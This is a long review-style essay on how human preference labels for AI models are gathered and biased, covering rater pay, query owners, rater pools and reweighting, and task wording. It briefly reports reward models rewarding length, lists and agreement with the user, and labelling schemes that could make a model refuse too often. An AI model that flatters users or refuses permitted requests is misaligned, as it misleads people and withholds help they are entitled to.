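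The $130 bonus made students spend about 40% longer on the questions than the $1.30 bonus did. But their accuracy improved significantly in only one of the six tasks, the bat-and-ball task. Even with the large bonus, students got between 40% and 90% of answers wrong, depending on the task. A panel of 68 researchers and students had predicted an average improvement of 25% from the larger bonus, and also 25% from introducing the small one. Introducing the small bonus made almost no difference to time or accuracy, though this comparison is weaker because the unpaid questions always came first.

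Some people get the bat-and-ball question wrong because they answer too quickly, and more effort helps with that. Many people get the mammogram question wrong because they don't know how to combine the three figures, and more effort doesn't help. Raters make both kinds of error. Better pay might get a rater who skims to notice that a reply contradicts itself, but it won't enable a rater who can't program to find a subtle bug.

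*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators choosing between two responses were more likely to agree with others if they re-read the text, but more likely to disagree if they went back and forth between the responses at least twice. The study didn't assign anyone to re-read, so it can't show that re-reading improves labels. Still, going back and forth looks more like indecision than neglect, and paying raters to do more of it may not help.

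Stakes matter more when people express preferences than when they solve problems. Enke and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which larger sums often changed behavior dramatically. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. When the stakes are high, players behave more as self-interest would predict.

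Preference labels are hypothetical choices, and a bigger bonus doesn't change that, because raters earn it by satisfying whoever checks their labels. None of these experiments involved AI responses, so they don't show in which direction labels would change if raters had a real stake in their choices.

### Google's study of query owners

Even a well-paid rater who has plenty of time and reads both replies about the wedding twice can't tell whether the user has already apologized or whether the siblings had been quarreling for years.

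Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, measured how much such knowledge affects judgments of web search results. They asked a large pool of Google's paid assessors in the United States to pick queries from their search histories that they had issued for personal reasons, and collected 23,530 queries over 19 weeks. In six experiments, assessors then saw a query with two sets of ten results side by side and chose the set they would prefer "if you were the user issuing the query," or said they had no preference.

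Each query went to its owner and to five other assessors from the same pool. The screen did not show assessors which queries were their own, though they might remember. Owners and non-owners therefore had the same employer, instructions and interface, which makes the study a good test of what the owner's knowledge adds.

For the first five experiments, the researchers built one set to be better on average, assuming that Google's ranking beats any rearrangement of it. They scored a choice of the better set as +1, no preference as 0 and a choice of the worse set as −1. The table gives the number of assessors needed to show a significant preference for the better set.

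| Experiment | Better set | Worse set | Owners needed | Non-owners needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Result 1, then 12–20 | Result 1, then 42–50 | 19 | 24 | 21% |
| 2 | Top 10 | Top 10 with two of results 2–5 swapped with two of results 6–10 | 191 | 322 | 41% |
| 3 | Top 10 | Results 11 and 12 inserted after result 1 | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| 4 | Result 1, then 12–20 | The same, with result 21 inserted in fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 | 11% |
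| 5 | Top 10 | Top 10 for the query without its third word | 24 | 43 | 44% |

Owners had higher average scores in all five experiments, although the difference was statistically significant only in experiments 1, 2 and 5. The differences were small, between 0.003 and 0.049 points, but they can let a company use far fewer assessors because the number needed falls with the square of the average score. If non-owners average 0.05 and owners 0.09, with the same spread, the company needs more than three times as many non-owners as owners.

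The owners' advantage differed between experiments. In experiment 5, which removed the word "Mastercard" from "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty," owners picked the worse set less often than non-owners did. In experiment 1, owners picked the worse set about as often as non-owners but were less likely to have no preference.

Memory may explain part of the advantage. In experiments 2, 3 and 5, the better set was Google's usual top ten, which owners could have seen when they first searched. Experiment 1 avoids this problem because both sets differ from the usual page in every position but the first. Its saving of 21% is therefore better evidence for the value of owners' knowledge than the savings above 40%. The standard for comparing the sets is also Google's own ranking, which isn't a record of whether anyone found what they needed.

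Experiment 6 compared two real versions of Google's search algorithm, neither of which was known to be better, on 4,420 queries. Google's evaluation methods had usually agreed, but they conflicted on the change between these two versions. Paid assessors had disliked the change, while live-traffic measures were much closer to neutral. In the new experiment, non-owners also disliked it but owners were roughly neutral, so the owners' judgments were closer to what happened in deployment.

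This is the study's only comparison with live users, and it is weak evidence. Google disclosed neither the change nor the traffic data, and Chouldechova and Mease concede that they can't make the argument convincing without them. They also chose the case because it was an anomaly. Owners were bound to score the change either higher or lower than non-owners did, and one of those differences would bring them closer to the live result, so a single match could easily be luck. Google's methods usually agree, which suggests that ordinary assessors were right about most changes.

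Voorhees had reached a more reassuring conclusion in 2000, using data from TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations. According to Chouldechova and Mease, Voorhees compared the judgments of people who had written the search topics with those of people who hadn't, and found that the difference didn't substantially affect how the systems compared with one another. The two studies are compatible, because non-owners also preferred the better set on average in all five of the constructed experiments, although it took larger samples to show it. Ownership seems to matter less for ranking systems over many queries than for judging a single query or a small change.

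A company can hire raters who have some of the missing knowledge. Chouldechova and Mease cite a study by Bailey and colleagues in which subject experts agreed with the people who wrote the topics more than non-experts did. In another, by Kinney and colleagues, general assessors judging programming and biomedical queries seemed to pay too much attention to whether the query's keywords stood out on the page. Expertise can correct that mistake, but experts still have to guess why a particular person made the request.

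People who judge their own queries are hard to recruit, because a company can't go from a logged query to the person behind it and ask for a rating. The queries that assessors chose contained about half as many spelling errors as ordinary Google queries.

### Users' own ratings of language models

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), from the HALIE project, reports an early comparison for language models. It used three versions of GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 Jumbo, all long obsolete. In one task, 39 crowd workers corrected summaries the models had written, and 18 other workers judged the uncorrected versions.

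The people who corrected the summaries rated TextDavinci the most helpful model, at 4.2 out of 5 compared with 3.4 for TextBabbage, and changed its summaries the least. The outside raters scored TextBabbage highest for relevance and consistency with the source, judging 89% of its summaries consistent, compared with 65% of TextDavinci's. TextBabbage copied much longer passages from the original, which tends to keep a summary accurate but may leave an editor with more to rewrite.

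The two groups answered different questions, which may explain the reversal as much as their different points of view do. The editors were also working on an assigned task and didn't need the summaries themselves. In a second task, writing metaphors, users were most satisfied with TextDavinci while outside raters rated its sentences lowest, but those differences could be due to chance.

More recently, *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether outsiders could predict users' choices. Eleven participants held 200 conversations with AI models on topics such as money and friendship, choosing between alternative replies at each turn. Three outsiders then read seven of the conversations and tried to predict the choices. They were right 50%, 63% and 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were worse at identifying what participants had wanted from the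 conversation, such as advice or a chance to vent. Their lists of goals overlapped with the participants' own by only 7% to 19%.

This was a tiny pilot, and the comparison put the outsiders at a disadvantage because one of the replies at each turn was the participant's own rewrite, which participants may have favored for reasons nobody else could see. Users' choices are also unstable. One of the three outsiders had been the participant in one of the seven conversations, and weeks later matched their own original choices only 60% of the time.

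Outsiders also have trouble identifying what people feel. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared the emotions that participants reported in customer-service chats with the labels that outside annotators gave to the same messages. Agreement averaged 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) gives some evidence that outside raters are at a disadvantage because they lack information. It tests AI agents that operate a computer, with another AI model playing the user. Two human annotators and an AI judge rated the results from outside the conversation. The simulated user also rated them, and its ratings were better at separating successful results from failures. The simulated user wasn't a person with a need, but unlike the human annotators, it knew the full need behind each task.

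Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't solve the problem either. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four AI judges could predict if real users would like parts of a personalized research tool's output. The judges had information about the users' papers and six worked examples, but did no better than always guessing the more common answer.

People who judge answers to their own requests also make mistakes, especially about whether an answer is correct. Lee and colleagues had 350 people solve crosswords with an AI helper. On all five puzzles, users rated TextDavinci more helpful than the other models. But it led to significantly more correct letters on only one puzzle, and on another its users did worse. Lee and colleagues suspect that users mistook confident, fluent errors for help.

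Expert knowledge can matter more than the user's perspective. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), participants rated how confident they felt about following AI advice on abuse carried out through technology and how difficult it seemed to follow. Their ratings didn't differ significantly between answers that experts had marked as perfect and those marked as flawed.

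Users' scores can also be poor summaries of their own experience. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), people scored models more generously than their interview answers implied, and the scores matched those answers only weakly. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) varied how it presented the models to participants and concluded that users' evaluations reflect their expectations more than the models' performance.

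Users, like paid raters, can make careless judgments. ChatGPT sometimes shows people two answers to their own question and asks which they prefer, but they have little reason to read both closely. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that a company can't plant test questions, because users write the prompts, and can't require anyone to judge the same pair twice. It proposes using a statistical model of each user's choices to estimate how attentive they are.

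## Which people and which prompts get sampled

A developer who collects preference labels samples both people and requests. Either sample can be unrepresentative of deployment, even when every rater is careful.

### How a rater pool forms

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents public data on how 1,500 people, born in 75 countries and recruited through the website Prolific, rated language models. The researchers accepted only people who spoke fluent English and lived in the country of their birth. Of the about 100,600 Prolific workers who met both conditions, some 70% lived in the United States or Britain, and all 6,584 of those in Africa lived in South Africa. The researchers set quotas for each country to offset this imbalance, but 65% of the final sample was White and most participants had a university degree.

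The task required a computer rather than a phone, took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour in every country. That rate buys more in Mexico than in Switzerland, so it may have attracted different kinds of people in each country. Of the 1,500 participants, 104 answered the opening survey but contributed no conversations. If they left because the task bored them, the remaining ratings come from people with more patience for chatbots than average.

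Earlier pools were much narrower. Kirk and colleagues note that 28 US residents supplied more than 80% of the feedback in an influential Anthropic dataset from 2022. Of the InstructGPT labelers who answered a demographic survey, 44% lived in the Philippines or Bangladesh.

### Invented and logged prompts

PRISM let participants write their own prompts but asked each person for two conversations about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Unguided conversations tended toward recipes, travel and popular culture, and controversial ones toward abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict. Of the 22 topics the researchers identified, only climate change had no significant link to the instructions. The instructions suited the researchers' aim of studying disagreement, but they probably made the average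 conversation more contentious than ordinary use.

People who can choose any topic in a paid study may not have a practical problem to bring, such as a broken spreadsheet. In the HUMAINE project, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talked to two models at once about any subject they liked. An AI classifier labeled 71.5% of the conversations as information seeking and only 2.4% as technical assistance. Participants also called the two models tied on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, compared with 10% for the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that open-ended conversations don't consistently bring those qualities out. A developer may therefore learn very little about rare failures from a sample of everyday prompts.

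Logged prompts come from people who wanted an answer, but researchers filter them heavily. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They kept only single-turn, non-toxic English prompts of 15 to 200 characters, and reworded the ambiguous ones. This removed long pasted documents, irritated follow-ups and half-explained requests, all of which a deployed model has to handle. Of the 26,070 open-ended prompts that remained, 58% asked for creative content. Kirk and colleagues also describe WildChat's users as a narrow community, because the chatbot was hosted on Hugging Face, a site popular with AI developers.

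A third method is to write prompts about topics taken from real discussions. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, collected recurring topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, then had an AI model turn them into prompts. Malaysians do argue about these topics, but they may not bring them to a chatbot.

### How preferences varied in PRISM

In each PRISM conversation, up to four models answered the participant's first message. The participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the highest-scoring model. The 21 models date from 2023 and are obsolete, but the variation in their rankings is still informative.

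Model rankings depended on the subject of the conversation and on who was rating. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, and one of Meta's Llama models fell seven places in Asia. The differences between groups could partly reflect the subjects people raised, since older participants, for instance, talked more about elections and travel. But when people of different backgrounds asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, their ratings of the answers still differed.

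The regional shifts are uncertain. Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 people were too noisy to separate the top ten models clearly, and only 60 of their participants were born in Asia.

PRISM's ranking also differed from that of Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous models. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and some open models did better. Arena visitors asked more about coding and other practical tasks, but they were also different people with different reasons for taking part, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the people.

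In a simulation, small groups of participants chose one model for everybody. Groups of 100 American men tended to choose models that suited the whole American sample less well than the models mixed groups chose. Groups of 100 White Americans did slightly better than mixed groups for the sample as a whole, but worse for its non-White members. Even the most popular model was an American participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared among the four answers, so a perfectly representative pool would still leave many users with a model they didn't prefer.

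### Retraining on different raters

PRISM shows that rankings change with the raters, but it doesn't show what happens to a model trained on their judgments. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The prompts all concerned gender and came from red-teaming, bias and alignment benchmarks. The researchers then trained seven open models on ratings from one group at a time, using the same number of ratings from each group in a comparison.

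Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. The difference between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was nearly as large. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by about 3.5 points. Each change affected only the quality the raters had judged. These effects are real but modest. In the same study, keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote lowered toxicity by about another 8 points.

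GPT-4o mini, an AI model, scored the results, so a low score for emotional awareness doesn't mean conservatives would find the model cold. Conservative raters had judged the original responses more generously than liberals had, and might be quite happy with the model trained on their ratings. Ali and colleagues show that the rater pool changes the model, but they didn't test whether a group prefers using the model trained on its own judgments.

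A varied pool can also lose its variety if the developer keeps only one winner per prompt. Chua and colleagues had three Malaysian participants mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so picking one winner would discard another that most raters accepted. This is weak evidence of distinct viewpoints, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would produce the same pattern on about 80% of prompts. Participants' written reasons are better evidence, since some defended the discarded responses on coherent local or cultural grounds.

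### Reweighting the raters

A developer who knows how the rater pool differs from the users can try to correct for the difference. Suppose group A makes up 80% of raters but only half of users, and everyone else belongs to group B. In a comparison with the current model, 60% of raters in group A and 35% of raters in group B prefer the new model.

Rater pool: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 35% = 55%

User population: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 35% = 47.5%

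The raw result favors releasing the new model, but the corrected result favors keeping the old one. The developer corrects the result by counting each rater in group A as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 of a vote and each rater in group B as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 votes. The error in the raw figure equals the mismatch in group A's share (0.3) times the gap between the groups' preferences (25 points), or 7.5 points. If the gap were only 5 points, the same mismatch would produce an error of 1.5 points.

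The correction makes the estimate less precise because it relies heavily on the few raters in group B. With 1,000 raters, the corrected figure has a margin of error of about 3.7 points, so the developer couldn't rule out that most users prefer the new model. Ruling that out would take about 2,200 raters with the same mix.

Petrova and colleagues apply the same idea to age, ethnicity and politics together. They estimate an average skill θ for each model and an adjustment u for each group, then weight the adjustments by w, the group's share of the census population:

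θ(population) = θ + (1/√3) × (Σ w·u for age + Σ w·u for ethnicity + Σ w·u for politics)

The factor 1/√3 keeps the sum of the three adjustments on the same scale as a single adjustment. Because the adjustments are added, a preference specific to older conservatives, for example, has no term of its own. The census is also only a stand-in for a product's users. They may be younger or richer than the population, and some use the product far more than others.

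All such corrections assume that, within each group, raters judge as users would:

P(prefers new model | group, rater) = P(prefers new model | group, user)

Weighting also requires some raters from every group, because it can't supply opinions that nobody collected. When Kirk and colleagues tried to match their samples to the census, they had no Asian women aged 45 to 54.

### What demographic matching misses

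People who choose annotation work may be more patient, more or less expert, or more experienced with AI than other people of the same age, sex and ethnicity. Suppose the old model writes long, thorough answers and the new one writes short ones. A 30-year-old woman who is paid to rate answers reads the long one to the end and likes it, while another who is using the product on her phone in a queue wants the short one. Recruiting more 30-year-old women through the same website would not remove this difference.

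If that happens in group B, the correction can do harm. Suppose 35% of its raters prefer the new model but 45% of its users would. The true figure among all users is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 45% = 52.5%. The corrected estimate of 47.5% leads to the wrong decision because it falls below half. The uncorrected estimate of 55% would have led to the right decision by luck.

The existing pools show signs of such differences. In PRISM's survey in late 2023, 28% of participants called themselves very familiar with language models and 10% not familiar at all. When asked how they had used such models, several participants mentioned paid studies like the one they were taking. HUMAINE participants could return for further rounds, so some were practiced raters.

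Matching a sample to the population more closely on measured traits can make it less representative on unmeasured ones. Kirk and colleagues dropped participants to bring their samples closer to the census, which cut the British sample from 282 people to 243 and the American one from 297 to 230. Some groups were still off by about 7 percentage points, and the smaller samples were less likely to represent unmeasured traits. A direct test of whether raters judge like users from the same demographic group would compare the two on the same requests. Neither PRISM nor HUMAINE includes such a comparison.

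### How much demographics explain

The evidence that demographics matter is strongest for age. In HUMAINE, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. But many of the 28 models had nearly equal scores, so a small change in preference could move a model several places. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which sells access to demographically selected samples.

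*Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tests models on marketing ideas, found by contrast that rankings were broadly consistent across the age groups between 25 and 64. The larger shifts came from groups with fewer than 200 evaluations each. The results may be compatible, since marketing ideas are a much narrower subject than open conversation.

Most research on individual raters concerns offensive language, and it has focused most on demographic differences in safety ratings. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators. It also cites Pei and Jurgens, who found systematic differences by age, gender, race and education.

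*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) offers one explanation for the conflict. It reanalyzes four datasets, including Pei and Jurgens's, with a statistical model that gives each rater a personal baseline. Without a baseline, one harsh rater who labels 50 comments can look like 50 pieces of evidence about that rater's demographic group. With it, no demographic trait had a clear effect by itself in two of the datasets, including Pei and Jurgens's. Combinations of traits still mattered. In one dataset, older raters gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives but higher ratings among liberals, so an average by age would hide both patterns.

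The same researchers split the raters of another dataset, who had judged the same comments under the same guidelines, into two halves with similar demographics. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. This suggests that demographically matched pools can judge differently. However, the method shrinks small effects toward zero, so some of the missing effects may be real but too weak to detect.

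Demographics can explain little about individuals' choices and still change a decision. In the reweighting example, group membership accounts for only about 6% of the variation in users' choices, yet ignoring it reverses the result. Whether this happens depends on the gap between group averages, how much the mix of groups differs between raters and users, and how evenly preferences are split. If 70% of raters preferred one model, a 7.5-point error wouldn't reverse the result.

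Which traits raters should share with users depends on the prompts. According to *Beyond Demographics* (2025), differences between raters seem strongest when the text concerns their own group, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic content. For ordinary requests, matching raters to users on how often they use chatbots and what for may be more useful. PRISM's survey covered both, and a company could compare the answers with its own usage records.

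## How the wording and format of the task change the answer

The same people judging the same material give different labels if the developer changes the question or the screen it appears on. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 American raters to five versions of one task. All five used the same definitions and the same 3,000 tweets, and asked whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. When both questions shared a screen, raters marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. When raters went through all their tweets for hate speech first and then again for offensive language, they marked 33.5% as hate speech.

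The single screen produced the lowest rates for both categories. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common design, because it takes the fewest clicks. They trained BERT, a language model widely used to classify text, on each set of labels, and the models made different predictions about new tweets. But the models were no better at predicting labels from the version they were trained on than labels from the others.

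AI labelers are also sensitive to task design, possibly more so than humans. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the same tweets under 12 task designs. The share of tweets that the models flagged had a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points across designs, compared with about 3 points across the five versions given to humans. The two sets of designs weren't identical, so the comparison is loose. Repeating one design gave nearly the same labels each time, so a developer who checked only for repeatability would have missed the variation between designs.

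### Scores, comparisons and ties

A rater can score each answer separately or choose between two. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of judgment from people on 500 pairs of answers by Alpaca-7B, an early open model. They converted the scores into preferences by comparing the two answers' scores. These preferences differed from the direct choices on about 59% of pairs.

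That figure makes the conflict look larger than it is. The formats picked opposite winners in only 14% of pairs. In another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a preference. Ordinary disagreement between people may explain much of the mismatch. Bansal and colleagues compared one rater's choices with the verdict of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the two formats against each other in the same way gives about 63%.

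Their second result is more worrying for developers. They trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5, and had each pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. People then judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people made comparisons, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time, the score-trained model's picks won 39.2%, and Alpaca's ordinary answers won 33.9%. When people gave scores instead, the two models' picks improved on Alpaca's ordinary win rate by similar amounts, 4.3 and 5 points. With 553 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a developer who trains and tests with the same format may partly be measuring how well the model suits that format.

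Whether the form allows ties matters most when many raters have no preference. Suppose 36% of raters prefer response A, 24% prefer response B and 40% have no preference. If the form allows ties, A wins 60% of the decided votes. If it forces a choice and the indifferent raters all pick B because it is longer, B wins 64% of the votes, and those raters' indifference is recorded as a preference for the longer response.

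A tie also doesn't show whether both answers were excellent or both were useless. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a public ranking of chatbots in which voters have separate buttons for "both good" and "both bad." The ranking formula counts both votes as the same tie, although the "both bad" votes would be useful for estimating how often models fail.

### One reply or a whole conversation

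Most preference labels cover a single reply. Suppose the user who missed the wedding asks for help with an apology. One response is a finished letter, and the other asks what the sister said when they last spoke. A rater who sees only this turn may well choose the finished letter, though the user might prefer the letter the assistant would write after hearing the answer.

Scale AI's format is closer to real use. People chat with a model for their own purposes, and the application occasionally offers them two replies to their latest message, one from the current model and one from another model. The conversation then continues from the reply they choose. These users know what came earlier and what they want, but they still choose before seeing how the conversation would continue after either reply. Scale AI didn't ask outsiders to judge the same pairs, so its data can't show how much taking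 part in the conversation changes the choice. The effect could be large, since outsiders in the small AttuneBench pilot often failed to predict participants' choices.

### What raters believe about the agent

Anyone who judges an unfinished exchange has to assume something about what would happen next. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied this assumption for agents, which are AI systems that act over many steps. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and much worse for a clumsy one. So a rater judging a clip of the car driving safely beside the cliff has to guess how well it will drive after training.

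Their model of preferences puts this guess into the formula that reward models use:

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = sigmoid(α × (A(clip 1) − A(clip 2)))

Here A is the advantage of the actions in a clip, or how much better they are than the agent's usual behavior, assuming the agent then acts as the rater expects. The number α sets how consistently the rater picks the better clip. Suppose a safe action is worth 0, and a risky one leads to a win worth 1 or a loss worth −1. A rater who thinks the agent will win 90% of the time values the risky action at 0.8 and prefers it. If the trained agent wins only 40% of the time, the risky action is worth −0.2, and the rater's label has trained the agent to take the worse action.

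Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as the one that would lead a rater to give the labels that produce the best agent training on those clips can achieve. This usually means judging for the agent that training will produce, which may be far from perfect. They also prove that if a wrong belief leads the rater to misjudge the value of one action by δ, the trained agent's expected total reward falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the one before. With γ at 0.9, the loss is at most ten times the error. The proof assumes that raters never make accidental errors and that the agent is simple and follows every label exactly.

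One test of this idea used simulated raters and an agent crossing a grid with cliffs. When half of the agent's moves were random, labels from a rater who knew this led to an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for a rater who assumed flawless moves. But when 10% of moves were random, labels from the rater who assumed flawless moves led to the better result, 3.11 compared with 1.47 for the rater who knew about them.

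To see whether real raters have such beliefs, the researchers showed one group of participants a video of a simulated car driving well, another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, both legally. After attention checks and balancing, 138 of 259 participants remained, and the analysis used only the answers they were extremely confident about.

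Participants who had seen the crashes favored the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small but statistically significant (p = 0.015), and the group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others. This is modest evidence, from driving only, that raters' beliefs about an agent affect their preferences. Similarly, raters who assume that a coding agent never deletes the wrong files may like it to delete old ones without asking. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about an agent's known limitations and regularly showing them its latest behavior.

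### Whose opinion the guidelines ask for

Instructions also tell raters whether to give their own opinion or apply somebody else's. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive. They gave 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 raters. One group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. Another applied detailed guidelines on hate speech. The third received only a short definition.

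| Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement corrected for chance (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition did not improve agreement, and the third group tended to disagree about the same posts as the first. A developer who defines "harmful" in one paragraph will therefore probably collect personal opinions while believing that raters are applying a standard.

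Each approach suits a different prediction. A company that wants to know how many users a response would offend needs raters' own opinions, from many people who resemble its users (dozens or even hundreds for each item, according to Röttger and colleagues). A company that wants to know whether a model follows its content policy needs detailed guidelines, and can treat disagreement as a sign that a rater made a mistake or that the guidelines are unclear. The 0.78 in the table is good evidence that people can apply those guidelines consistently, but not that users share the view behind them.

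### Whether an item has a feature or breaks a rule

Detailed guidelines often break a judgment into factual questions. A school might ban meals high in sugar, have raters mark which meals are high in sugar, and count every marked meal as a violation. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this gives the same result as asking raters directly if a meal breaks the rule.

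Researchers invented four codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's rules on dogs, and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features. For each code, one group of raters said whether each feature was present in an item, without knowing about the code. The researchers counted the item as a violation if a rater marked any of the three. Another group read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Each code covered 2,000 images or texts, and 20 people judged every item in each condition.

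Raters who knew about the rule were less likely to find a violation, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and by less than 8 points for clothing and comments. Judgments made with and without knowledge of the rule differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Among meals whose features raters disagreed about, they differed on 63%.

Part of the gap could come from errors adding up across features. If raters wrongly mark each of three absent features 10% of the time, 27% of them will mark at least one, and the item will look like a violation. But raters who knew the rule also marked 11 of the 12 features less often. Asking them about the features before rather than after the violation made no significant difference to their verdicts. The gap also remained when the researchers told raters who didn't know the rule what the judgment was for, such as whether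 clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting."

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could hurt someone. Mistakenly calling a medium-sized dog large is harmless, but wrongly ruling that it breaks the building's code could leave the owner without a home. No real dog owner was at risk in the experiment, so the gap could be different when raters know their verdicts have consequences.

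Models trained on the feature labels predicted people's direct verdicts less accurately than models trained on the verdicts themselves, and they found too many violations. Accuracy fell by as much as it did from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to direct verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5%, while moving to a larger model improved it by 2.1%.

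This complicates the InstructGPT project's switch from asking raters about potential harm to asking narrower questions, such as whether an output contains violent content. A developer who counts all violent content as harmful will probably flag more outputs than people would if asked directly whether each output was harmful. A model trained on those labels might refuse too often. The effect could be modest, since the gap was small for comments, which are the closest of the four cases to chatbot text.

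Balagopalan and colleagues note that they would call both of Röttger's approaches descriptive, because both ask what a post is and neither asks whether it violates a rule. A developer therefore has to decide separately whose standard raters should apply and whether to ask them if a post is a violation.

### Length, formatting and tone

When the instructions leave room for personal taste, the look of an answer strongly influences which one people choose. In Scale AI's comparisons, a reply 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These users were judging replies to their own messages, so knowing the purpose of a request doesn't remove the influence of length.

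Chatbot Arena tries to separate style from substance in its rankings. The method, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced, adds a term for style to the usual formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference)

In this formula, γ is the estimated effect of a feature. For length, the style difference is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length, so 20 extra tokens count for much more in a short answer than in a long one. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) applied an extended version and found a coefficient of 0.238 for length, about eight times that for headings, and almost no effect for emoji. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) also used Arena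 votes and found that people strongly disliked tentative answers, which is a problem when the honest answer is uncertain.

The size of the length effect varies widely. *PRIMEAPE* reports an extreme case in which people judging the relevance of answers in Hindi preferred the longer one 85.6% of the time. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), by contrast, the chosen answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. Bansal and colleagues found no clear difference in length either.

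Longer answers often contain more information, so none of these figures shows that people like length itself. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time while keeping the rest of the content much the same. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers.

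On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model favored them (+0.36). The likely explanation is that when only one of two answers in the training data used a list, raters had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. They may have chosen it because it was better organized, but a reward model is trained only on which answer won, so it can learn to reward lists even when they don't improve the organization. In such cases, the raters' choices may be sound even though the trained model does something they would dislike.

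The evidence that more detailed criteria improve ratings is mixed. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluations favored answers with factual errors over answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring accuracy and other qualities separately improved AI judges' ratings considerably but did not significantly improve those of crowd workers, who may still have lacked the knowledge to check accuracy.

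### From a first impression to weeks of use

In a brief comparison, raters can prefer a response for qualities that matter less once someone uses it. Seeing two answers side by side makes differences in warmth or layout obvious, but a user typically sees only one. Raters also treat length and confidence as signs of quality when they can't easily check the content. A user who runs the code or sends the apology finds out whether it worked and no longer has to rely on those signs.

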